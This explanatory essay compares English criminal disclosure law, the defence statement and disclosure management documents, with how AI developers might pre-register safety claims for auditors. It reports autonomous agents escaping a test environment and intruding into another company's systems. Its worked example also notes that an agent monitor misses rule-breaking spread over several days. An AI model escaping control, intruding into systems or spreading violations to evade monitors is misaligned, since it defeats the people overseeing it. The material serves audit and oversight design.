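# Stating a position before disclosure: the defence statement and pre-registered safety claims for AI systems

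## Why requests for evidence grow, and what a statement in advance is meant to do

Disclosure means that one side hands over material the other may need to test a case or a claim. In a criminal prosecution in England and Wales, the police and the prosecutor hold most of the evidence and must by law pass on what might help the accused. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious offences, the accused must in return set out in writing what is in dispute before asking a judge to order more disclosure. AI companies and their outside auditors are now arguing similarly over how much of a company's internal evidence an auditor may see and on what terms. One possible answer, borrowed from the courts, is for a company to put its safety claims on record first and for auditors then to ask for evidence that bears on those claims.

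### The problem of relevance

*Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), a review for the Home Secretary, describes criminal disclosure as the prosecution passing information to the defence so that the defence can argue the strongest version of its case. The evidence that the prosecution puts before the jury causes little difficulty, because the defence receives it anyway. The difficulty comes from unused material, which is relevant material that investigators gathered but the prosecution does not rely on at trial. It includes statements from witnesses whom nobody will call, the contents of phones, laboratory notes and hours of video.

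The prosecutor can read every page but does not know what the accused will say in court, while the accused has little idea what is in the files. Suppose the police hold footage from a car park five miles from the scene of an assault, and the suspect's car appears in it. If the suspect admits the blow and pleads self-defence, the footage is probably worthless. If the suspect denies being at the scene, it may lead to an acquittal. The relevance of a document depends on what is in dispute. Until someone states that, a careful defence lawyer has every reason to ask for everything, because asking takes little effort and a forgotten item may be important.

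Digital records have greatly increased the work that caution requires. According to Fisher, the largest investigation on the system of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, contains 48 million documents. An officer who read one document a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 400 years to read them all.

### From withheld evidence to the 1996 Act

English judges had long trusted prosecutors to act fairly, as Gross (2011) recounts in *Review of Disclosure in Criminal Proceedings*. The Court of Appeal did not hold until 1946 that prosecutors must make available to the defence a witness who they know can give material evidence. In 1981 the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, issued guidelines that introduced the term "unused material" and told prosecutors to hand it over if it had "some bearing" on the offence and its circumstances, but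 prosecutors kept wide discretion. Bahra and Ramble (2019), in *Tackling Disclosure in the Criminal Courts*, note that a prosecutor could withhold a statement that seemed untrue because it might be useful in cross-examination if the defence called the witness.

The Court of Appeal then quashed a series of convictions, including those of the Guildford Four in 1989 and the Birmingham Six in 1991, both in terrorism cases from the 1970s. The most important of these cases for disclosure was that of Judith Ward, convicted in 1974 of several bombings, including one that killed twelve people on a coach on the M62 motorway. The prosecution had relied on her admissions and on scientific evidence that she and her belongings carried traces of nitroglycerine. In 1992, after Ward had spent eighteen years in prison, the court found that three government scientists had deliberately withheld experimental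 data because it might damage the prosecution case. Prosecutors had also failed to disclose interview records and medical reports that supported her defence that none of her confessions could be trusted.

The judges responded by imposing a very wide duty of disclosure on the prosecution. They held that an accused benefits from being able to see everything material that the prosecution has collected, not only the part it chose to use. The prosecution had to disclose scientific evidence even if the defence did not request it. The facts of the case partly explain this, because a defence lawyer could hardly have asked for the experimental data by name without knowing that it existed.

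Police complained that disclosure had become too generous. On Gross's reading, investigators now had to disclose virtually everything they had gathered or created, except what had to stay secret in the public interest, and the defence held something "akin to a blank cheque". Lawyers describe such open access as giving the defence the "keys to the warehouse". The barristers' chambers 6KBW notes that Canada's Supreme Court came close to it in 1991, reasoning that the defence, not the prosecutor, should decide whether an unused statement is worth putting in evidence. In England, the Court of Appeal soon confined the duty to what was material. Gross and Fisher both later considered open access and rejected it, Fisher partly because the state would have to spend much more on criminal justice.

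The government set up the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice in 1991, as the miscarriages of justice came to light, and it reported in July 1993. In a passage that Bahra and Ramble reproduce, the commissioners supported the aim of the recent judgments but thought the burden on the prosecution was unreasonable. They said prosecutors could have to disclose matters whose relevance was "speculative in the extreme", and that many cases involved too much material for full disclosure to be practicable, perhaps hundreds of thousands of separate transactions. They proposed disclosure in two stages. Prosecutors would disclose a first batch automatically, and the defence would get more only by establishing its relevance, with a judge settling disagreements. In return, the accused would give a general indication of the defence.

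Ministers were also concerned about police time. Hansard (1993) records Charles Wardle telling Parliament that the Home Secretary was considering the Commission's recommendations for "reducing the burdens on the police". According to Fisher, the government's bill went further than the Commission. It narrowed the test for disclosure and was meant to reduce the area of dispute as far as possible before trial. The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, as first passed, required prosecutors to disclose at the outset only material they themselves thought might undermine their case. Wider disclosure followed once the accused had served a defence statement, a written account of the defence and the facts in dispute.

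The defence statement was meant to curb bulky disclosure and speculative requests. It offered little protection against the kind of concealment that kept Ward in prison, and it created a risk that investigators and prosecutors would concentrate on what the defence asserted. Bahra and Ramble quote a 2018 review by the Attorney General's office, which criticised those who did this and disregarded "matters unknown to the defence" that would have become part of its case had it heard of them.

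### What an AI auditor may ask for

An AI developer is the company that builds a system and holds the evidence about it. Its safety claims are statements that a named risk from a named system is absent, low or controlled, for instance that a model gives no real help to someone planning a cyberattack. An auditor is an independent body that uses non-public information to check such claims and the practices behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks for auditors. The first is to verify the developer's claims. The second, which does not start from those claims, is to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, regulations and good practice in the industry.

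The range of evidence that Brundage and colleagues discuss shows that the two tasks together can involve almost any part of a company.

| What an auditor may ask for | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model access: putting questions to the finished system, inspecting its internal calculations, or testing a version without safeguards | What the system can do, including the worst case if the safeguards fail |
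| Test logs | Whether the developer picked out its favourable results |
| Training records, training data and accounts of computing power | Whether the company has trained systems that it has not disclosed |
| Internal messages, meeting notes, incident reports and logs of decisions | Whether staff follow the company's stated policies |
| Interviews with staff | Matters that the documents cover poorly |

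The less an audit relies on the developer's word, the more evidence the auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and accepts the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, which they think infeasible today, several independent teams inspect the company continuously, sometimes without warning, aiming to rule out deliberate deception. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the upper two.

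Besides the cost, developers worry that giving evaluators access could expose their data, models and trade secrets. Even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a rival, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. Deeper access carries a greater risk, because a thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the model itself. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), people familiar with talks between evaluators and Anthropic and OpenAI describe a fear that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The companies cannot simply withhold whatever is commercially sensitive. Another person, who knew of past dealings with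 the developers, told Reuters that what they treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies have said they would welcome outside evaluators on the premises, and that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such access. The one outside inquiry into a serious recent incident had much tighter terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal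 and colleagues.

The right amount of access also depends on the claim being tested, and Goyal and colleagues have some experimental evidence for this. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model's interior it could see. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than seeing the interior when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. But seeing the interior was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments simulated audits of small models that the researchers had built, so the quantities will not carry over to an audit of a leading developer, though the general pattern probably will. As with the car park footage, nobody can say how much access is enough until someone has said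 what the audit should establish.

### Fishing, and requests that name an issue

Fishing means asking for material in the hope that something useful turns up, without naming an issue it bears on. In *R v H*, a 2004 House of Lords judgment that Gross quotes, Lord Bingham described defendants who make vague allegations and then ask for disclosure on a large scale, hoping that something in it will support the allegations. He added that courts should not read either side's case restrictively. In a foreword to new guidelines, the Attorney General (2005) restated the "golden rule" that prosecutors must disclose all material that weakens their case or strengthens the defence, and asked defence lawyers to avoid "fishing expeditions".

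Naming the issue in dispute can narrow a request for evidence, as two invented examples show. A man on trial for robbing a shop, who disputes that he is the person the witness saw, could ask for footage recorded between 8.45 and 9.15 p.m. by the two cameras facing the shop door, instead of all the video that the police collected. Likewise, an auditor checking a developer's claim that its released model gives attackers no real help could ask for the results of every test of that model's ability to break into computers, including unpublished runs, instead of all the developer's records of safety testing.

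When a request names the issue it concerns, the holder of the material knows where to look, and a judge or other referee can settle a dispute over the request by asking whether the material bears on that issue. Such a request can still be large, since every run of a test could amount to a great many files. The auditor does not have to know that a particular unpublished run exists, only that the developer's claim would be weaker if one had gone badly.

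Somebody has to define the issue, though, and in the Crown Court the accused does so. In an AI audit, the obvious candidate is the developer, who could do it through pre-registration, which here means committing to a safety claim in a dated record before anyone asks for evidence. The accused states a position to obtain material that the prosecution holds, whereas a developer would be making claims about material it holds itself. This raises the question of whether AI developers should register their safety claims before auditors request evidence. Doing so might focus the requests and reduce fishing, or it might mainly let developers choose where auditors look.

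## How the defence statement works in the Crown Court

In the Crown Court, the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* requires the prosecutor to make a first round of disclosure and the accused to reply with a defence statement. The prosecutor then reviews the unused material again, after which the accused may ask a judge to order more disclosure. Magistrates' courts, which decide about 95% of criminal cases by Fisher's account, do not require a defence statement, but an accused who gives none there cannot apply for further disclosure. The statement is therefore compulsory in a small share of prosecutions, though these include the most serious.

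### The first round of disclosure

*The Crown v R & Others* (2015), a Court of Appeal judgment about cases with vast electronic files, describes the disclosure test in section 3 of the Act as a single test. The prosecutor must hand over any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the case against the accused "or of assisting the case for the accused". The material can be of any kind, including objects, provided that the prosecutor holds it because of the case or has inspected it in connection with the case. A prosecutor who finds no such material must tell the accused so in writing, under the current text of *Part I Disclosure*, the part of the Act that contains these rules.

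Under the earlier text of *Part I Disclosure*, the prosecutor had to disclose helpful material only in the second round, and only if it might assist the defence "as disclosed by the defence statement". The Criminal Justice Act 2003 set one test for both rounds, which no longer depends on the prosecutor's opinion, so an accused should now receive helpful material before saying anything about the defence. Fisher found that some officers were still unsure whether the test was objective or a matter of their own judgment.

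At this stage the prosecutor often has to guess what the trial will be about, usually from what the suspect told the police in interview. The Attorney General's *AG Guidelines 2022 Revision Publication* (2022) lists what to consider, including whether the defence might use an item to cross-examine a witness, or to argue that the judge should exclude evidence or halt the case. An item might also help to explain what the accused did, or bear on the medical evidence. Two items that mean little separately may meet the test together. Prosecutors presume they should disclose some common records, such as emergency calls, a complainant's earlier accounts and the previous convictions of prosecution witnesses, but they still have to apply the test to each one.

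The prosecutor need not disclose material that is neutral or would harm the accused's case. In *Regina v. H* (2004), the House of Lords gave the example of Edwards, who had said he thought he was dealing in jewellery when the goods were heroin. It later emerged that he had been involved in supplying heroin before the undercover operation against him began. That information could only have damaged his defence, so the present rule would not have required the prosecution to disclose it.

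After the first round of disclosure, the accused has some idea of what else exists. The police must list the relevant unused material on schedules, and the defence ordinarily receives the schedule of non-sensitive items, as the Home Office explains in *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). A defence lawyer can then ask for an item by its number. The schedule becomes less useful as the volume of material grows. The Court of Appeal accepted that officers cannot list perhaps millions of emails one by one, so they may cover a large batch with a single entry, as long as they separately list anything that might meet the disclosure test.

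### What the accused must put in writing

Section 5 requires the accused to give a defence statement once the prosecutor has complied with section 3 "or purports to comply with it". Because of those last few words, the accused cannot wait until the prosecutor's initial disclosure is perfect. The Court of Appeal considers that a search for perfection at this stage "is likely to be illusory", and that a case can move on while the prosecutor is still filling gaps. Regulations made in 2011 give the accused 28 days to provide the statement, which a judge can extend.

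Section 6A lists what the statement must contain. The list has grown since Parliament passed the Act, when the equivalent rules were in section 5.

| Subject | Required in 1996 | Required now |
|---|---|---|
| The defence | Its nature "in general terms" | Its nature, including any particular defence, such as self-defence |
| What is in dispute | The matters on which the accused disagrees with the prosecution | The matters of fact on which the accused disagrees |
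| Reasons | Why the accused disputes each matter | The same |
| The accused's own version | Nothing further | Particulars of the facts on which the accused will rely |
| Points of law | Nothing | Any point the accused will take, including objections to evidence, and the legal authorities for it |
| Alibi | Each witness's name and address, or information that would help to find the witness | The same, with the witness's date of birth |

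Most of the newer requirements came from the Criminal Justice Act 2003 and took effect in England and Wales in April 2005. The duty to give particulars of the facts the accused relies on took effect in November 2008, under another Act. Under the 1996 wording, a man accused of assault could say he acted in self-defence, list what he disputed and explain why. He must now also set out the facts behind his defence, such as who moved first and what he saw in the other man's hand.

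The alibi rules are the most exact. An alibi is evidence that the accused was somewhere else when the offence took place, or was in a place that makes his presence at the scene unlikely. An accused who relies on one must give the details he knows of every witness he believes can support it, and any information he has that would help to trace witnesses whose details he doesn't know. The police can then find and question those witnesses before the trial.

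The Attorney General's 2022 guidelines say that a defence statement should not describe the defence in ambiguous or limited terms, and give the bare words "self-defence" and "consent" as examples. A prosecutor who receives such a statement should challenge it in writing, copy the challenge to the court and ask the judge to direct the accused to provide a better one. An accused may still decline to offer any version of events. The Bar Council's *Defence Statements* (2014), a note for barristers last reviewed in 2025, says that a statement that "simply puts the Crown to proof" satisfies section 6A. An accused who serves one complies with the law, but gives the prosecutor little to look for and has few stated issues on which to base a request for disclosure.

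The Court of Appeal held in *Rochford* in 2010 that lawyers must not advise a client to give no defence statement. Under section 11, a jury may hold certain failures against the accused.

### Where the statement narrows disclosure

The defence statement first affects what the prosecution looks for. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the prosecutor should promptly send it to the investigator, with advice on the key issues, what to look for in the unused material and any new lines of inquiry. The disclosure officer, who examines the unused material for the prosecutor, must then review that material again. Under section 7A, the prosecutor must disclose anything that now meets the disclosure test or tell the accused in writing that there is nothing more to disclose.

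The wording of the test is the same in both reviews, but by the second the prosecutor knows more about the accused's case. This can increase disclosure as well as reduce it. A taxi receipt that looked neutral in the first review becomes important once the accused says he was in the taxi. The second review is also more focused, because officers know which names, dates and places matter and can spend less time on points the accused concedes.

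The statement limits disclosure more directly when the defence asks for further material. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, prosecutors should ordinarily answer a request only if it concerns an issue identified in the defence statement. Otherwise, the prosecutor should obtain a further or amended statement before considering the request. A refusal on this ground is therefore provisional, since the accused can revive the request by identifying the issue it concerns. The Attorney General has since issued a newer edition, effective from 29 May 2024, with changes to the guidance on digital material. The rule on requests also appears in *Southwark Practice Note No.1/2024* (2024), which took effect that July and explains how judges at the Crown Court at Southwark, a London court with many large fraud trials, manage such cases.

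If the prosecutor still refuses, the accused can make a section 8 application, which asks a judge to order disclosure. The accused must already have given a defence statement and must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the prosecution has undisclosed material that section 7A requires it to disclose. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the application must describe the material, give grounds for thinking that the prosecutor has it and explain why it meets the test for disclosure, and speculative requests are not allowed.

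The Crown Court at Southwark is stricter about tying disclosure requests to the defence statement. Its judges require an applicant to specify documents or categories of document and to show that they are relevant to clearly identified issues in the statement. They do not allow the defence to pursue unfocused requests in general correspondence. A template for prosecutors, attached to the practice note, warns that the prosecution will answer "shopping lists" by asking for particulars. Many defendants could not be so specific, but the note says that those in fraud cases are likely to know their own business affairs and so can identify precisely what they want.

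Section 8 also covers only material that the prosecutor holds, has inspected or has a right to obtain from the investigators. It does not cover a bank's records or a hospital's files if investigators never collected them. In that case the defence would have to argue that obtaining the records was a reasonable line of inquiry.

The Act is now less strict than the practice. In its 1996 form, section 8 allowed an application only for material that might assist the defence set out in the statement. It now covers anything that section 7A requires the prosecutor to disclose, including material that undermines the prosecution on a point the accused never raised. The requirement to tie each request to a stated issue comes mostly from the Attorney General's guidelines and the way judges manage cases. The Attorney General cautions that the guidelines are not meant to be "an unequivocal statement of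 the law". A judge should therefore still refuse a request that is tied to no issue, but on the ground that the applicant has shown no reason to think that the material meets the test for disclosure. An applicant who could show that the material undermined the prosecution would have a good claim to it, even if the defence statement did not mention the point.

Lord Bingham's warning about vague allegations in *Regina v. H* is the leading authority against broad requests, and the facts show the sort of request the judges meant. The police alleged that H, a timber merchant, had put two kilograms of heroin into a van bound for the premises of a second man, C. Both men denied knowing anything about drugs and said they had dealt only in timber that day. In his defence statement, H accused a police officer of lying and ended with a far-reaching request for documents. C asked for all material about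 any informants in the investigation, to help prepare his defence and "to establish the legality of the operation".

The House of Lords said that courts must analyse both sides' cases carefully, to find the specific facts the prosecution wants to prove and the specific grounds on which the accused resists. The appeal was about whether the trial judge had been right to want an independent lawyer appointed to argue for the defendants about secret material. The House of Lords held that he had acted too early, because he had not yet examined the material in detail. It did not decide whether H and C should have the documents, so its remarks on broad requests are authoritative guidance, cited in later guidelines, but did not settle how specific a request must be.

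### What the prosecution must disclose in any case

None of these limits applies to the prosecution's basic duty. In the first round of disclosure, before the accused has stated a position, the prosecutor must hand over evidence that undermines the prosecution's case. Under section 7A, the duty continues until the accused is acquitted or convicted, or the prosecutor drops the case. If a laboratory discovers that it mixed up two blood samples, the prosecutor must tell the accused, whether the accused has given a detailed statement, merely put the prosecution to proof or unlawfully given no statement. The prosecutor must do so even if the defence statement accepts the blood evidence and disputes something else. After a conviction, prosecutors should still disclose anything that might cast doubt on its safety, according to the Attorney General's guidelines.

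The main exception covers material that the public has an interest in keeping secret, such as the identity of an informer. Only a court can allow the prosecutor to withhold such material once it meets the test for disclosure. The House of Lords set out a series of questions for the judge, who must first examine the material in detail. If disclosure would create a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest, the judge considers whether a summary, an edited copy or a formal admission by the prosecution would protect the accused well enough. The judge must restrict disclosure as little as possible. If the restriction would make the trial unfair, the judge must order fuller disclosure, even if the prosecution may then have to abandon the case.

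In practice, what the accused receives under this duty depends on how thoroughly officers search the files. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, prosecutors need not examine every word they hold for something that might conceivably help the accused, but they must disclose any material meeting the test that they become aware of or that somebody draws to their attention. A helpful message in a file that nobody opens will not be disclosed, even though the accused is entitled to it. The defence statement influences which files officers open, so they are less likely to search thoroughly for material on a point it omits, although the duty applies equally to that material.

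### A wounding charge and two requests

An invented case shows how the stages fit together. The police charge a man with wounding after he cut another man's face with a glass in a fight outside a pub. The complainant says that he had no quarrel with the accused, was holding nothing and did not see the blow coming. He has given the police his phone, and they have copied four years of messages, photographs and emails from it. The accused answered no questions in interview.

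In the first round the prosecutor discloses a recording of an emergency call in which a passer-by describes two men shouting at each other. The prosecutor also discloses a record of the complainant's conviction for assault and a police station note of bruises on the accused's arm. The accused has not yet mentioned self-defence, but the prosecutor can see that these items may weaken the complainant's account.

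The accused then gives his defence statement. He says that the complainant had been threatening him all week over a £900 debt, and that outside the pub the complainant came up to him, punched him and raised a bottle. He says he struck once, because he thought the bottle was about to hit him. He disputes the claims that there was no quarrel and that the complainant was holding nothing, and explains why.

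The accused's lawyer asks for the complainant's messages from the seven days before the fight. The accused has two of the threats on his own phone, and a mutual friend has told him that the complainant sent others around that time. The police schedule lists the copied phone, so the prosecutor has the material. Messages about the debt or a plan to confront the accused would contradict the complainant and support the accused's account of why he was afraid. The request should succeed, and if the prosecutor refused it, the lawyer would have good grounds for a section 8 application. Somebody would then search that week's messages and disclose those that meet the test, but the defence would not be entitled to read the rest, such as any messages to the complainant's doctor.

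Suppose the lawyer instead asks for the entire contents of the phone, arguing that they may show what sort of man the complainant is. The lawyer has not linked this request to any issue in the statement or given any reason to expect something useful in most of the four years of data. Granting it would also intrude on the private lives of the complainant and everyone who wrote to him. The Attorney General's guidelines on digital material call for an incremental approach and the least intrusive means possible. The prosecutor should refuse and ask which disputed fact the request concerns. If the lawyer can add a second issue to the statement, for instance that the complainant had threatened other debtors with bottles, a further search using suitable search terms might be justified.

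While searching the phone, an officer finds a message in which the complainant told a cousin, ten days after the fight, that he had swung first. The message falls outside the week that the lawyer requested, but the prosecutor must disclose it because it undermines the prosecution case.

The successful request for one week of messages depended on the accused knowing which week to ask for. He knew because he had lived through it and had kept two of the threats. If the complainant had planned an ambush with friends and never contacted him, the accused would have had no reason to choose that week. He would have had to rely on a police officer looking for signs of a plan without being asked to.

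### The prosecution's own advance statement

The prosecution puts its position in writing before the accused does. In a Crown Court case, the prosecutor should prepare a disclosure management document, which sets out the issues as the prosecution sees them and how it has searched its material. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the prosecutor sends this document to the defence with the first round of disclosure and updates it as the case develops. It may cover the lines of inquiry that investigators followed, how they examined phones and computers, and what they did about material held by others. In the template from the Crown Court at Southwark, the prosecutor also states which lines of inquiry investigators did not follow and why.

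The prosecution's document gives the defence something specific to challenge. In the Crown Court at Southwark's template, the prosecution invites the accused to say if it has misunderstood the defence, missed an issue or overlooked somebody who holds relevant material. If the defence complains late about the general approach, the prosecutor will show the court the document and ask the defence to justify the delay. The prosecution therefore has a record of its explanation, and the defence can look for gaps early. The prosecution writes this document and also holds the evidence, as an AI developer would, so in that respect the document is a closer parallel to a developer's advance claims than the defence statement is.

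The need for such a document is clearest in *The Crown v R & Others*. Investigators had seized computers containing about seven terabytes of data, more than in the largest case on the Serious Fraud Office's system at the time of Fisher's report. The case spent five years in the Crown Court without getting past the first round of disclosure. The trial judge halted the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process, and the prosecution appealed. The Court of Appeal called the history of the case a "debacle" and explained how the first round should work when there is too much material for anyone to read in full.

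The Court of Appeal said that the prosecution has to be "in the driving seat" at this stage because the true issues may still be unclear. The prosecution should choose the software, propose search terms and explain what it is and is not doing. The defence must then engage with the plan. The law requires prosecutors to disclose whatever meets the test but does not prescribe the method, so they may search by keyword or examine a sample. They may have to repeat the exercise after the defence statement arrives or in response to a reasoned request, but this does not make the first search improper.

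The Court of Appeal relied on an earlier case, *Pearson and Cadman*, in which a defence expert estimated that reading all the seized computer material would take a lifetime or more. The judges in that case approved a keyword search, but added that when the prosecution only samples its material, it becomes more important for the prosecution to explain exactly how it did so and what it has not disclosed as a result. Without that explanation, the defence cannot tell whether a search found nothing because there was nothing to find or because somebody chose the wrong keywords.

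Both sides' statements help determine the search terms. The guidelines say that the prosecution will usually give the defence its terms and invite it to suggest more. In the wounding case, the police might start with the accused's name. He could add the nickname by which the complainant knew him and the name of the man who had arranged the loan. If he suggested "money", the police could object that such a common word would return too many irrelevant messages, and the two sides would try to agree on a narrower term.

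Judges supervise the whole process. In *The Crown v R & Others*, the Court of Appeal held that a judge who sees a plainly inadequate approach must give orders to correct it. The court rejected the argument by counsel for the Attorney General that a judge could do little more than offer guidance during the first round, since nobody had yet identified the issues. Judges should also respect the order of the stages and move the case quickly towards a defence statement, so that they can make informed decisions on further requests. A judge who tries to settle every disclosure question before the accused has stated a position risks repeating the five-year delay.

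### A written reply from the defence in the largest cases

An accused can still say very little in response to the disclosure management document. Fisher notes that defendants are generally encouraged, but not legally obliged, to engage with the prosecution over unused material. He therefore proposes an Intensive Disclosure Regime for serious, complex or very large Crown Court cases. A judge could place a case in the regime after hearing both sides at the first main hearing, even if the prosecution had not asked for it. The prosecution would have to update its disclosure management document with full details of any advanced technology it was using to manage and search the material, and the judge could order more detail.

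The defence would have to answer in a matching document. The Home Office reproduces the list of matters on which Fisher would require it to comment:

- the issues for trial, as they appear at that stage;
- whether it agrees with the prosecution's approach to disclosure, with reasons based on the Act;
- further categories of material that the prosecution should review;
- whether it accepts the methods for searching digital material;
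- other people or organisations that hold relevant material, and any problems with the schedules;
- the search terms to use, and material that nobody needs to examine.

The judge would resolve the remaining disagreements at a separate hearing. The disclosure officer would have to attend, along with the lawyers in charge of disclosure and of the trial. The judge could also decide how much to tell the defence about the prosecution's software, and whether to give the defence access to it.

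The reply would address the search itself, whereas a defence statement covers what happened and why the accused disputes the charge, and leaves the prosecutor to work out what this means for the search. The defence could therefore object to a poor set of keywords before officers spent months using it. The reply would also ask the defence to agree that some material needs no examination. This could save a great deal of work, but it is risky for the accused, because their lawyers would be giving up a search of files they had never seen.

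Under this regime a defendant who refused to engage would risk adverse consequences. Fisher also recommended that judges receiving a section 8 application consider how far the defence had engaged with the prosecution's document. Both prosecutors and defence lawyers had told him that some applications were tactical, though he described this evidence as anecdotal and the practice as limited. He wanted the state to pay defence lawyers adequately for the early work in legally aided cases. Fisher met more than 200 people, but the criminal justice system could not supply the data he needed to check their accounts. The case for the new regime therefore rests on the reasoned judgment of experienced practitioners, and nobody has yet measured its effects.

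Sir Brian Leveson, who had presided over *The Crown v R & Others*, endorsed the idea in his February 2026 review of the criminal courts. He wanted to use section 29 of the 1996 Act, which governs special preparatory hearings, to define the eligible cases, whereas Fisher would have relied more on the judge's discretion. The Home Office's response of July 2026 noted the difference but did not choose between the two approaches. The government committed to "exploring a pilot", which could show how the regime would work, what it would cost and whether it would save time. It will also look at the similar measures in use at Southwark, where judges already require the defence to comment in writing on the prosecution's document.

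The government was also cautious about a simpler proposal to require prosecutors in ordinary Crown Court cases to serve their document at least seven days before the first main hearing. The Home Office thought it premature to commit to this while other court reforms were undecided, and again favoured a pilot. It warned that a rigid deadline could encourage prosecutors to produce poorer documents.

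## What a pre-registered safety claim would contain, and where the comparison with the accused breaks down

In a criminal trial, the charge defines what the prosecution has to prove, and the defence statement builds on it. An AI audit starts without a charge, so if a developer's safety claims are used to decide which requests for evidence are relevant, they must be precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a given file bears on them.

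Many published claims are too vague for that. The machine learning paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer stating that, according to its own evaluation, a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure. To check this, a reader would need to know what the evaluation covered, how the developer ran it, who scored the answers and by what criteria. An auditor who had only the statement would not know how many files to request.

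The same paper distinguishes test scores from safety claims. A score only describes how a model performed on a test. It becomes part of a safety claim when the developer uses it to argue that the model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that the company may release it. Auditors mostly want to test that argument, which developers often leave unwritten.

### The parts of a usable claim

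A hypothetical developer's staff use AI agents to write and run code. A second AI system, the monitor, reads what the agents do and alerts a person when an agent breaks a rule, for instance by copying passwords or switching off a log. To test the monitor, a separate team deliberately makes agents break rules and counts how many of these planted violations the monitor flags. The developer wants to claim that the monitor flags at least 95% of them. A usable version of that claim would have eight parts.

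| Part of the claim | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3 of the monitor, watching agents that run on one named model |
| Risk | An agent breaks a rule inside the company and nobody finds out |
| Conditions of use | Coding work by staff, with every action logged; customers' use excluded |
| Measure | Share of planted violations that the monitor flags within ten minutes |
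| Threshold | At least 95% |
| Evidence relied on | One test with 200 planted violations |
| Known contrary evidence | In an earlier trial, the monitor missed 9 of 40 violations that agents had spread over several days |
| What would falsify the claim | A test result too low to fit a true rate of 95% |

Most of these entries limit what an auditor can usefully ask for. Customer logs are irrelevant to the claim because it excludes customers' use, though an auditor may well object to that exclusion. If the developer moves its agents to a new model, the claim lapses until somebody repeats the test. The ten-minute limit makes alert times relevant, since an alert that reaches staff the next morning would not count.

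The entry for contrary evidence is the one the developer has least reason to fill in. It is also the hardest for an auditor to supply, because only the company knows about the earlier trial. Without it, the claim could mislead even if every other part were accurate. The nine misses suggest that the monitor struggles with slow violations. An auditor who knew of them would ask how many of the 200 planted violations took place over several days. If none did, the test left out the kind of violation the monitor was already known to miss.

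The wording of a claim also affects how much evidence is relevant to it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes absolute claims (e.g. that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved businesses) from marginal claims (e.g. that it is at least as safe as the previous version). A marginal claim is often easier to support, but it makes the older version's test records relevant too, and it can be true even if both systems are dangerous.

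### Whether 190 out of 200 is enough

Suppose the monitor flags 190 of the 200 planted violations, which is exactly 95%. The claim is true of that test, but the developer means it to cover violations of this kind in general. A different sample of 200 would have produced a slightly different count. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 91% to 97%. A monitor that caught only 92% of violations in general would still flag 190 or more in about 7% of such tests. The result therefore neither establishes nor refutes the claim that the monitor catches at least 95%.

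To avoid arguing about this afterwards, the developer would have to register a decision rule along with the threshold. A strict rule would treat the claim as established only if the whole interval lay at or above 95%, and as falsified only if the whole interval lay below 95%. With 200 planted violations, the monitor would need to flag at least 197 to pass. A count of 183 or fewer would falsify the claim, and any count from 184 to 196 would leave it open.

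Under that rule, even a monitor that catches 97% of violations would reach 197 in only about 15% of tests. The developer could run a larger test, such as one with 2,000 planted violations, where flagging 1,920 (96%) would be enough, or it could make a weaker claim. The 190 flags do support a claim that the monitor catches at least 90% of violations.

The developer needs to choose the rule before the test, because once it has seen the result it could choose a rule that suits it. It could decide that "at least 95%" had always meant only the share in the sample. It could also drop the ten violations the monitor missed, on the grounds that they were unfair or badly made, which would change the result from 190 out of 200 to 190 out of 190.

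These figures assume that the 200 violations are separate draws from the kind of violation the claim covers. If the team planted 200 near-copies of one trick, it would learn little more than from a single attempt. Real violations may also be harder to spot than planted ones, and planting more of them would not correct for that.

### The argument from a test to a risk

Safety cases are meant to fill that gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and companies already use them for nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous technologies. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following fixed design rules was enough to make a plant safe.

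*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method would work for advanced AI. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone else, ideally an independent auditor, reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. The case must state the scope in which it holds, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them and the evidence for each argument. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, not merely show that it ran the best available tests.

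Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for an imaginary chatbot is far more specific than most published claims. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried, and supports this by testing for particular dangerous abilities. The sketch also allows a margin for improvement, to cover a year of better prompting and some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not suggest that such a case would be good enough for a real system.

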